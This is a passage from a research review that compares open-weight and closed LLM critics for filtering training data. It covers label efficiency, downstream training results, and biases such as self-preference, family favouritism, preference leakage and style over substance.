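Such training takes a lot of labels. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 50,013 response pairs from 17 sources and fine-tuned four open-weight models to match the reference labels. With 256 labels per source, the models' accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.9 points. With all of the training data, about 37,500 pairs, it rose by 1.6 to 9.2 points.

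They found a method that needs fewer labels. A model compares two responses on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and detail, and a simple formula learns how much each quality should count:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})}}$$

Each d records which response has more of a quality, each w is the learned weight of that quality, and b is a constant. The model does not change. With 256 labels per source, this method beat fine-tuning for all four models, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. It works because models' judgments of the qualities often match even when their choices of winner differ. Their judgments matched less often on factual accuracy, where two models that chose different winners gave the same answer only 64% of the time. Asking about 87 qualities in both orders takes 174 requests per pair, so a large filter would need a shorter list.

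### Checks on working filters

Few projects test a critic on the data it filters, but *From Procedures to Permissions* does. On its random sample of 100 examples, the open-weight GLM-5.2 and the closed GPT-6 Sol made the same decision 91 times.

The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for such a proportion:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

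The two critics' observed agreement rate of 0.91, with n = 100 and z = 1.96, gives an interval of 0.895 ± 0.057, or roughly 84% to 95%. They might therefore disagree on about 210 to 720 of the 4,413 examples.

GLM-5.2 kept 65% of the full dataset. If GPT-6 Sol kept the same share but decided independently, the two would agree about 55% of the time by chance. Correcting for this gives a κ of about 0.80, which is still strong agreement.

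The paper reports the critics' agreement only on the overall decision. GLM-5.2 rejected 895 examples at least partly for wrong or incomplete work, and 385 at least partly for seeming unnatural. The critics may have agreed more on one of these criteria than the other. Nobody labelled the sample by hand, so it is unclear which critic was right in the nine disputed cases.

The accuracies of two critics can differ by at most the share of cases on which they disagree, because when they make the same keep-or-reject decision, they are both right or both wrong. On this sample, that limit is nine percentage points. Both critics could still be right 95% of the time or only 60%, so their agreement rate doesn't show how accurate either one is.

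For *DKL*, experts checked the filter by examining 100 question-answer pairs about two technical books. They judged 24 of them ill-formed, for instance because a question made no sense without its original context. Llama 3.1 70B's filter caught 71% of these, or about 17 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 85%.

The paper does not report how many good pairs the filter removed, but its other figures allow an estimate. The filter discarded 26% of the first book's pairs, and experts had called 18% of that book's sample ill-formed. The filter caught 71% of the ill-formed pairs, or 13% of all pairs, so the other 13% or so that it discarded must have been good. That is about a sixth of the good pairs, and the second book gives a similar result. The filter therefore kept about 0.84 of the good pairs (t) and 0.29 of the ill-formed ones (f), close to the weaker critic B. Losing good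 examples does little harm when filtering test questions, as here, but a project filtering training data might prefer a lower threshold.

### When the closed critic is a poor standard

Agreement with a closed model is a useful measure only if the closed model judges the task well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the benchmark includes only the 92 pairs whose labels they felt strongly about. The team estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time (95% interval about 50% to 69%), while guessing would score 50%.

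An open critic that copied Fable 5 perfectly would also score 60%. One that agreed with it on 90% of the pairs could score from 50% to 70%. A project that chose its critic by agreement with Fable 5 might therefore reject a more accurate one.

Research proposals are unusually hard to judge, but critics also struggle with other data. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, every judge tested was near chance at evaluating prose without a reference answer, and Jev's confidence barely indicated which of its verdicts were wrong. For such data, a cascade has no reliable critic to fall back on, and a project needs human judgments to find out whether any model, open or closed, can do the filtering.

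## Does data chosen by an open critic train an equally good model?

In the two most direct tests, models trained on data chosen by open critics mostly scored within 1.5 points of models trained on a closed critic's choices, and sometimes scored higher. Neither test repeated the training runs, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Several other studies replaced a closed critic with a small model that imitates it or with a simple statistical score. Their results are encouraging, but these studies either changed the selection method along with the critic or left the closed critic out of the comparison.

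### The ideal experiment

A downstream test trains a model on each critic's selection. The test is fair only if the critic is all that differs, so both critics have to rate the same pool with the same prompt. Researchers also need a random selection and a selection by length as controls, since two critics can tie because neither is better than chance.

The result of a training run also depends on its seed, a number that fixes the order of the examples and other random choices. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and the researchers train n models for each critic. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the critics' averages is then about

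$$1.96\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If the standard deviation between training runs is 0.5 points, the margin of error is 1.4 points with one run per critic and 0.5 with eight. Yang and colleagues' Llama model had a standard deviation of 1.3 points over two runs on their full dataset, which would make the margin 3.6 points with one run per critic. A project that can accept a loss of half a point should say so in advance and train enough models to rule out a larger loss.

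The evaluator should be unrelated to either critic, since a related model might share that critic's biases. Tests that a program can score avoid this problem.

### Preference labels in Tülu 3

Before settling on GPT-4o as the critic for Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues ran a test close to this design. Three closed critics and two open-weight ones labelled the same 10,000 prompts and responses, drawn at random from UltraFeedback. The team trained a model with DPO on each set of labels:

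| Benchmark | GPT-4o (closed) | Llama 3.1 405B (open) | GPT-4 Turbo (closed) | GPT-4o mini (closed) | Llama 3.1 70B (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average** | **57.3** | **57.2** | **57.0** | **56.9** | **56.6** |
| MMLU | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.1 | 56.0 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| PopQA | 30.1 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 30.4 | 30.2 |
| BigBenchHard | 66.3 | 67.4 | 66.4 | 66.2 | 66.6 |
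| HumanEval | 87.0 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 80.7 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K | 75.3 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| DROP | 62.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 60.7 | 62.1 |
| MATH | 20.3 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 20.1 |
| IFEval | 60.4 | 59.0 | 59.9 | 60.1 | 58.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 20.6 | 21.5 | 20.6 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Safety | 62.7 | 62.8 | 62.2 | 61.6 | 62.2 |

The averages span only 0.7 points. The larger Llama came within 0.1 points of GPT-4o and beat the other two closed critics, while the smaller Llama came last.

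The individual benchmarks do not consistently favour either kind of critic. All three closed critics beat both Llamas on HumanEval and IFEval, while both Llamas beat all three closed critics on BigBenchHard and HumanEval+. HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval with stricter tests, so the opposite results on those two benchmarks look like noise. Even if the choice of critic made no difference, we would expect two or three of the twelve benchmarks to split this cleanly by chance.

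Other choices made a larger difference. In a separate experiment on UltraFeedback, training for three passes over the data instead of one lowered the average from 57.3 to 53.4. Replacing UltraFeedback with the project's best mixture of preference data gained 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B model.

The experiment is close to ideal in most respects. Every critic had the same prompts, responses and number of examples, and only the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark used a GPT model as evaluator. But the paper reports no repeated seeds, and the comparison has no run with randomly assigned labels. The separate experiment started from a model that averaged 55.7. If the comparison of critics started from a similar model, preference training raised the average by at most 1.6 points, which left little room for differences between critics.

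The critic in this test also labelled preference pairs rather than removing examples. Every prompt stayed in the training set, so the critic could not change the mix of subjects by rejecting most of the coding examples. If it ranked two good responses in the wrong order, the model still learned from a good one. The result is therefore weak evidence about a filter like AlpaGasus's.

The choice of open critic can still matter. The two open reward models that Xu and colleagues tried for Magpie led to AlpacaEval 2 scores 6.6 points apart, more than twice the largest gap in the table above.

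### Three critics rate the same pool

*Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, by Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), is a better guide to filtering. They had the closed GPT-4o mini and the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B rate about 300,000 examples from five public datasets on the 0-to-5 scale that Yang and colleagues later adopted.

The team's method, DS2, first corrects scores that look wrong. It then selects the 10,000 examples with the highest corrected scores, favoring unusual examples to break ties.

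The correction relies on a score transition matrix, which lists how often a critic gives each score to examples of each true quality. Here is an invented matrix for a critic that only labels examples good or bad:

| True quality | Labelled bad | Labelled good |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80% | 20% |
| Good | 10% | 90% |

This critic keeps 90% of the good examples (t = 0.9) and 20% of the bad ones (f = 0.2). Measuring these rates normally requires human labels. Pang and colleagues instead estimate them from how consistently the critic labels similar examples. They convert each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, find its two nearest neighbours, and assume that all three examples have the same true quality.

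If a share p of the examples is good and the critic's errors are independent, the chance that it labels one given member of such a group good is P₁. The chances for two given members and for all three are P₂ and P₃:

$$P_1 = pt + (1-p)f, \qquad P_2 = pt^2 + (1-p)f^2, \qquad P_3 = pt^3 + (1-p)f^3$$

Suppose the label counts give P₁ = 0.48, P₂ = 0.348 and P₃ = 0.2964. If the critic approves good examples more often than bad ones, the only solution is that 40% of the examples are good (p = 0.4) and the critic approves 90% of the good ones (t = 0.9) and 20% of the bad ones (f = 0.2). A quarter of the examples labelled good are then bad, since 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.48 = 0.25. DS2 uses this share to decide how many labels to change, starting with those that differ most from their neighbours' labels. It also limits the correction, which would otherwise pull too many high scores down to 3, the most common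 score.

The method can fix inconsistencies such as the scores of 4, 3 and 1 that GPT-4o mini gave to three almost identical lists of uses for artificial intelligence. But it can go wrong when a small difference in wording matters. Answers of 17:15 and 17:25 to the question about the train would be close neighbours, although only one is right. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that it matters less here because their critics also rate rarity and informativeness.

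They fine-tuned three base models on each selection and averaged the scores on five benchmarks:

| Selection | Critic | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300,000 examples | None | 57.7 | 50.6 | 38.0 |
| Random 10,000 | None | 57.4 | 49.3 | 35.8 |
| Highest scores only | GPT-4o mini | 58.1 | 50.1 | 36.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 48.8 | 35.9 |
| | Mistral 7B | 58.7 | 49.8 | 35.2 |
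| DS2 without correction | GPT-4o mini | 60.2 | 51.5 | 36.1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2 | 50.0 | 35.5 |
| | Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 51.4 | 37.7 |
| DS2 with correction | GPT-4o mini | 61.4 | 52.0 | 36.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 | 51.1 | 37.4 |
| | Mistral 7B | 61.1 | 51.4 | 38.0 |

Correction reduced the gap between the best and worst critic from 1.6 points to 0.6, averaged over the three base models. Mistral was slightly ahead of GPT-4o mini both before and after correction, so the gap did not separate closed critics from open ones. In tests with other amounts of data, correction narrowed the gap for selections of 2,500 to 20,000 examples but widened it slightly for 40,000.

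Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The maths benchmark had only 200 questions, which alone gives the Llama 3.1 average a standard error of about 0.7 points. Correction raised GPT-4o mini's result from 60.2 to 61.4, but nearly all of that gain came from eleven more correct answers in maths. Only the random-selection result is an average over three seeds.

A critic's consistency did not predict how useful its selection was. Before correction, GPT-4o mini's scores were within a point of the neighbours' scores, on average, for 81.0% of examples, compared with 70.2% for Mistral and 58.3% for Llama. Yet Mistral's selection trained models at least as good as GPT-4o mini's. Combining the three critics' top-rated examples gave 58.2 with Llama 3.1 as the base model and 48.9 with Mistral, no better than the highest scores from a single critic.

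The closed critic had a clearer lead when the team kept only 1,000 examples. With Llama 3.1 as the base model, the model trained on GPT-4o mini's corrected selection averaged 54.8, compared with 51.2 for Mistral's and 49.3 for Llama's. Most of that lead came from TruthfulQA, where all three fine-tuned models scored lower than the base model. With Mistral as the base model, the lead was only half a point.

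The result also depended on the evaluator. GPT-4o mini compared each model's answers to the 80 open-ended questions in Vicuna-Bench with those of a model trained on all the data. Counting ties as half a win, the Llama 3.1 model trained on GPT-4o mini's highest-scoring examples won 74.4% of comparisons. The models trained on Llama's and Mistral's choices won 60.9% and 63.1%, although all three had almost the same benchmark averages. The benchmarks may miss a real advantage, or GPT-4o mini may favor the same qualities when judging answers as it did when scoring training data.

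### Small critics trained on closed verdicts

A project can also buy a few thousand ratings from a closed model and train a small open critic on them to rate the remaining data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) did this for their Deita project in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* They took 2,000 Alpaca examples and had ChatGPT rewrite each response five times, making it more helpful or detailed each time. ChatGPT then ranked and scored the six versions together, and the team trained LLaMA 7B to predict the scores. They trained a second critic in the same way to rate the complexity of instructions.

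Rating the versions together was important. When ChatGPT rated one example at a time, it gave most of them similar scores, as it had for AlpaGasus, so it was hard to pick out the best few.

Liu and colleagues used different critics to select 6,000 examples by response quality and trained LLaMA 13B on each selection. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, out of 10:

| Selection | Higher-quality pool | Lower-quality pool |
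|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT, from 50,000 examples | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Trained critic, from 50,000 examples | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Trained critic, from the whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Longest responses, from the whole pool | 5.94 | 5.65 |

The trained critic beat ChatGPT, which had been used to train it, on both pools. The critic for complexity did the same, by 5.73 to 5.16 on one and 5.29 to 4.87 on the other. The scoring method changed along with the critic, so this doesn't prove that the open model was the better judge. ChatGPT might have done as well if it had been given several versions of each example to compare.

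The trained critic's main advantage was its low cost. The team could not afford to have ChatGPT rate all of either pool, so ChatGPT rated 50,000 examples from each. On the higher-quality pool, the trained critic was no better than random selection when it chose from the same 50,000 examples, but it did better when it could choose from all 300,000. On the lower-quality pool of 100,000 examples, choosing the longest responses worked almost as well as using the trained critic.

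Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) needed even fewer verdicts from a closed model for *IterSelectTune*. They looked for instructions that the base model, Llama 2 7B, could not yet handle. The base model answered 400 instructions, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the one in the dataset. If the base model's answer was no better, the instruction counted as hard. They then trained BERT, a small text classifier, to predict this label from the instruction alone. They repeated the process three times with new batches, so the classifier was trained on 1,600 GPT-4 verdicts in total.

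Selection from a pool of 120,000 examples gave the classifier's prediction a weight of 0.7 and similarity to known hard instructions a weight of 0.3. The examples were also grouped by meaning to keep the selection varied. A model trained on the selected 20% of the pool averaged 46.15 on eight benchmarks, compared with 44.06 for the full pool and 41.62 for a random 20%. On MT-Bench, the three models scored 5.23, 4.82 and 4.73 respectively.

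The gain was less general than the average suggests. About 60% of the lead over random selection came from RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the model trained on selected data scored 78.7 and the one trained on randomly chosen data scored 56.7. With Llama 2 13B as the base model, training on the selected data scored about the same as training on the full pool (49.24 and 49.21).

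The classifier's reported accuracy of 96.87% is also weak evidence that the classifier works well. GPT-4 had called 381 of the 400 instructions in the final batch hard, so always answering "hard" would have been right about 95% of the time on that batch. The classifier also does not take the response as input, so it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

Song and colleagues' complete method beat random selection. They did not train a model on data that GPT-4 had selected from the whole pool, so their experiment does not show how much was lost by using a classifier that imitates GPT-4 instead of GPT-4 itself.

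### Filtering with GPT-2

The cheapest critic in these studies was GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It is far too weak to write a sensible verdict, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, needed only the probabilities it assigns to words. They calculated an instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score for each example:

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{perplexity of the response given the instruction}}{\text{perplexity of the response alone}}$$

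Perplexity is high when a model predicts a text poorly. If a response has a perplexity of 20 alone and 12 after the instruction, the score is 12/20, or 0.6, so the instruction helped a lot. If the perplexity falls only to 18, the score is 0.9, and the method treats the example as harder and more useful for training. A score above 1 means the instruction made the response less predictable, and the method drops the example.

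The team selected 5%, 10% or 15% of Alpaca's examples and trained Llama 2 7B on them. GPT-4 compared each model with one trained on all of Alpaca, using 218 instructions. The table gives the share of wins minus the share of losses, plus 1, so a figure above 1 means that the smaller selection was better:

| Selection | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| Variety only | 0.927 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
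| Perplexity from GPT-2 | 0.261 | 0.569 | 0.610 |
| IFD from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 1.133 | 1.101 | 1.193 |
| IFD from GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 1.165 | 1.046 | 1.193 |
| IFD from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 1.064 | 1.165 | 1.128 |
| IFD from GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | 1.096 | 1.197 | 1.156 |
| IFD from Llama 2 7B | 1.303 | 1.330 | 1.294 |

GPT-2 beat random selection at every size and filtered the data about 20 times faster than Llama 2 7B. Its selections also worked for a larger model, Llama 2 13B, which scored 1.174, 1.069 and 1.142. Training the 13B model on the 5% of the data that GPT-2 selected raised its AlpacaEval score from 35.0% to 45.7%.

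Llama 2 7B chose better data for itself than any of the smaller models did. GPT-2 ranked the examples in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.68, but only 28% of the examples in its top 5% were also in Llama's. Two critics can choose mostly different examples, and both selections can still train a better model than the full dataset does, though the gains differ. Li and colleagues attribute Llama's advantage to using the same model for filtering and training.

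The comparison did not include a closed critic, so it cannot show whether GPT-2 could replace ChatGPT. The IFD score may also work badly on other data. When Liu and colleagues tried it for Deita, it did about as well as random selection on their higher-quality pool (5.91 against 5.84 for random) but far worse on the lower-quality one (2.46 against 4.93). Many of the hard-to-predict responses in that lower-quality pool may simply have been bad.

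### Why a stronger critic can choose worse data

In *SynthRL* (2025), Wu, Ni and colleagues found that replacing a small open critic with a stronger closed one made the trained model worse. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model that reads images and text, to solve visual maths problems.

The team first picked questions that the model answered correctly in at least 12 of 16 attempts. The closed Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each one to be harder while keeping the same answer. Another model, the verifier, then attempted the new question 16 times, and the question had to meet two conditions:

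$$c_{\text{new}} \ge 4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_{\text{new}} \le c_{\text{old}} - 2$$

Here c is the number of attempts that reach the original answer. The first condition tests correctness, because if several attempts reach the original answer, the rewritten question probably still has that answer. The second tests difficulty by requiring fewer successes than before.

In the standard version, the model in training was also the verifier. Wu and colleagues compared this with three alternatives, starting from about 4,000 original questions:

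| Training data | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original questions only | 56.5% |
| With new questions, verified by the model itself | 57.2% |
| With new questions, verified by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.7% |
| With new questions, verified by the model itself in one attempt | 56.5% |
| With new questions, unverified | 55.8% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 59.3% on the maths benchmark MathVerse, compared with 47.9% for the untrained Qwen model. Yet training on the questions Gemini approved worked no better than training on unverified ones.

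Whether an answer is correct does not depend on which model is trained on it, so a more accurate critic should be better at removing wrong answers. Difficulty, however, depends on the student. Suppose Qwen solved an original question 15 times out of 16, so that a new version passes with 4 to 13 successes. If Gemini solves the new version 15 times and Qwen would solve it 6 times, filtering with Gemini rejects a useful question as too easy. If Gemini solves it 8 times and Qwen would never solve it, the question passes, but Qwen has no successful attempts to learn from.

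A project that filters for difficulty therefore has good reason to use the model it is training, which it can already run. Llama 2 7B's success at choosing its own training data also supports this. A closed model's ratings of general difficulty can still help, as they did when OpenThoughts kept the coding questions that GPT-4o mini rated hardest.

The experiment is a limited test of critics. The two verifiers used the same thresholds, so they probably accepted different numbers of questions. The paper reports each model's best checkpoint on the five benchmarks and reports no repeat runs with different seeds, so it is unclear whether the 1.5-point difference would hold up. Gemini 2.0 Flash also helped mark the final answers, although this evidently did not favour the data it had selected. Difficulty may also affect reinforcement learning differently from supervised fine-tuning, where the model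 can learn from a written solution to a problem it never solves itself.

### Few direct comparisons from 2026

Few studies directly compare newer open and closed critics on the same pool of training data. Much of the recent work tests only how well critics judge, without training models on the data they choose. For example, *OSReward* (2026) finds that the leading open-weight judges are slightly worse than closed ones at assessing computer tasks. *From Procedures to Permissions* used GPT-6 Sol to judge only 100 examples, too few to train a separate model on the ones it selected.

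The closest study from 2026, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measures both how accurate critics' verdicts are and how well models train on the data they choose. The two did not always improve together. Finer rating scales often improved the trained model without consistently making the critic more accurate, probably because they separated responses that a coarse scale would have left tied. Judging several items in one request reduced the number of calls but generally made both the verdicts and the trained model worse. Joint rating had helped Deita's critic, but there ChatGPT was comparing versions of the same example. These findings concern how to use a critic, and a project comparing an open critic with a closed one would need to keep choices such as the rating scale and the number of items per request the same for both.

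Such a comparison need not take much compute. Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B version of Tülu 3 on about 271,000 preference pairs in 10 hours, using eight H100 GPUs. At that speed, training on 10,000 pairs takes about 22 minutes, so repeating their comparison of five critics with eight seeds each would take about 15 hours on the same machine, plus the time to test the 40 models.

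## What goes wrong when one model family generates, filters and evaluates?

The generator's characteristic patterns enter the training data, and a critic with the same preferences keeps them. If the evaluator shares those preferences, it scores the trained model higher for having learned the patterns, so the score can rise without any gain in accuracy. Most of the evidence concerns evaluators related to the generator. The effect seems smaller when the evaluator is related only to the critic, though few experiments have tested this.

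### A worked example with length

Suppose a generator writes one short and one long answer to each question, and 70% of each kind are right. A critic then picks one answer per question for training, and it picks the long one 80% of the time, whether or not that answer is right. A model trained on these choices writes long answers 80% of the time, compared with half the time for a model trained on answers picked at random. Both models are right 70% of the time.

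An evaluator with the same taste now compares the two models. It picks the longer answer 80% of the time when the lengths differ, and guesses when they don't. The first model's answer is the longer one in 40% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.5) and the shorter one in 10% (0.2 × 0.5). Its win rate is

$$0.40 \times 0.80 + 0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.50 \times 0.50 = 0.59$$

The project could report this 59% as proof that its critic works, and testing on more questions would make the false result look more certain. An evaluator with an answer key would score both models at 70%. AlpaGasus was vulnerable to this kind of error because its critic and evaluator both came from OpenAI.

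### Do models favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality deserves. A high rate of self-votes does not by itself prove self-preference, because a strong model's answers are often better than the alternatives. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for their true quality.

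Another problem, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) points out, is that a model that answers a question wrongly is often bad at judging other answers to it. If the model gives its own wrong answer a 40% chance of beating a right answer, and gives another model's wrong answer a 37% chance of beating that same right answer, only three percentage points are self-preference.

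Roytburg and colleagues applied this correction to four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, poor judgment accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance after the correction. On AlpacaEval questions, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning, but only 4.9 percentage points remained after the correction. More remained for Qwen2.5 32B (11.9 points) and Gemma 2 9B (22.9 points).

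A critic may pass a bad example because it favors outputs from its own model family or because it judges poorly. The harm is the same, but the remedy differs. A critic from another family can avoid self-preference, while poor judgment calls for a more capable critic or a reference answer.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then rated one another's sets and their own from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten rated their own sets higher on average. Among the eight models whose ratings varied enough to be informative, this preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge.

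A bias returned when the prompt labelled the sets by source. The same sets averaged about 4.9 when the prompt called them "your own selection" and 4.5 when it attributed them to another language model, regardless of their actual source. A filtering script should therefore hide the generator's name from the critic.

### Favouring the family

Models also favour answers from other models in their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from four open-weight families on answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total.

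The obvious calculation compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure Qwen looked very biased and Yi hardly at all, but this was mostly because Qwen's answers were better. The team instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge:

$$\text{lift}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \ne f} P(j,f)$$

Judges from all four model families gave more support to their own family's answers than the other judges did. On a scale where 0.5 means an even split, Gemma's answers received average support of 0.543 from the Gemma judge and 0.459 from the other three, a difference of 8.4 percentage points. The difference was 7.6 points for both Yi and Qwen and 3.4 for Llama. Adding human verdicts to the analysis did not shrink the effect.

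Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. The judges assigned a typical token about a 50% probability in answers from their own family and 25% in answers from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues note that this does not establish a cause, because good text may also be easier to predict. The study used only open models from 2024.

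### Preference leakage

The family effect can also extend to a model that was only trained on the outputs of a model related to the evaluator. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then compared these student models in pairs, with both students' teachers as evaluators.

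Their leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA} - M_A}{M_A} + \frac{W_{BB} - M_B}{M_B}\right), \qquad M_A = \frac{W_{AA} + W_{AB}}{2}$$

W_AA is student A's win rate when A's teacher evaluates, and W_AB is its win rate when B's teacher does. M_A is the average of the two, and M_B is the corresponding average for student B. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins, each student averages 50% and the score is 20%.

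Averaged over two benchmarks, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Students based on Qwen2.5 14B showed the same pattern. A score near zero can mean that neither evaluator is biased or that both have the same bias, because the score only detects disagreement between them. Using evaluators from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent evaluations.

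Li and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students to compare different kinds of relationship:

| Link between the training data and the evaluator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The evaluator wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A student of the evaluator wrote the answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A closely related version wrote the answers | 8.9% |
| A more distant version from the same family wrote the answers | 2.8% |
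| The evaluator only chose the better of two existing answers, for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to critics, because the related model there selected training text but didn't write any. The score was 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on the other. This suggests that sharing a generator with the evaluator is much riskier than sharing a critic, although the evidence comes from one pair of models.

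Leakage grew with the share of training data written by the evaluator, with no clear threshold below which it stopped. It was weakest on maths questions and stronger on writing and programming. The evaluators were roughly at chance when asked to recognise their own students' answers, so the bias probably did not depend on recognising them. But a small text classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

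### When style outweighs substance

Even unrelated evaluators can share a preference for style. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied this on Arena-Hard, where a GPT model compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. They made four altered versions of their top-scoring model's answers. For one version, they changed an important fact in each answer. For the other three, they told GPT-4o mini to rewrite the answers but keep every factual claim.

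| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Users may well dislike sarcasm, but a filter with these priorities would keep a polite false answer over a short correct one. The judge here was GPT-4o mini, and newer models are much better at spotting errors. Small critics are more worrying, because the ones Huang and colleagues tested mostly preferred polished wrong answers to correct ones.

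Feuer and colleagues also built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests with known answers. They used it to examine three Llama 3 8B models, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, before and after DPO on UltraFeedback:

| Fine-tuning data | Stage | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | Before DPO | 18.0 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 |
| | After DPO | 40.8 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
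| Tülu | Before DPO | 4.3 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 |
| | After DPO | 12.4 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| UltraChat | Before DPO | 9.2 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| | After DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 |

A GPT-4-class critic labelled the preference pairs and GPT-4 graded Arena-Hard, so the critic and the evaluator were related. Arena-Hard scores rose sharply while world knowledge fell slightly in all three cases. Some of the improvement was real, such as the Magpie model's five-point gain in safety. But anyone who saw only the Arena-Hard scores would have greatly overestimated the progress and missed the loss of knowledge.

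### Open critics have biases too

Switching to an open critic replaces one set of preferences with another. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds a length bias in three of the four models it examines, but not in the fourth, a Skywork critic. It warns that a critic's overall accuracy can hide such differences.

Some open critics are also too generous. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) had two open-weight models rate the quality of instructions in samples of 30,000 examples from the Tülu 3 dataset and from SmolTalk, a dataset for training small chat models. Qwen2-72B rated far more of the instructions "excellent" than Llama 3.3 70B did and rarely used the lower ratings. The team therefore chose Llama, whose ratings were more spread out. Checking whether they were also more accurate would require human labels.

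With a fixed threshold, the number of examples kept can depend heavily on the critic. Suppose a strict critic rates 15,000 of 30,000 examples "excellent" and a generous one rates 24,000 "excellent". Keeping only those examples leaves 9,000 more with the generous critic. Keeping 15,000 from each critic doesn't fully solve the problem, because the generous critic's top 24,000 all have the same rating, and the project would have to choose among them at random or by some other measure.

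Two of the open-weight judges in Chae and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, had a similar fault. On every criterion, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores. If those scores were 5 and 6, raising the threshold from 5 to 7 would discard at least 81% of the data. A project should check the distribution of scores before setting a threshold.

In pairwise judging, the order of the answers can matter more than their content. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the answers, the Gemma judge changed its choice of winner in 78.8% of pairs. Random errors cannot explain this. If a judge picks its true favourite with probability p each time, the chance that its two verdicts conflict is

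$$2p(1-p) \le 0.5$$

A rate above one half means the judge is following the order. If a project used this judge to label preference pairs and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, it would lose nearly four fifths of the pairs.

Ratings can also distort the mix of subjects. Djuhera and colleagues selected about 80,000 of the highest-rated examples from a pool of about 200,000. The share of requests for information fell to 12%, from 25% in the Tülu sample and 20% in the SmolTalk sample. They then added 3,000 examples from the depleted categories, a kind of repair the AlpaGasus team did not test. The retrained Llama model's score rose from 66.6% to 69.5% on school maths and from 48.8% to 51.2% on HumanEval, a gain of only four problems. Its average over 14 benchmarks barely changed.

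### Does it help to use several generators?

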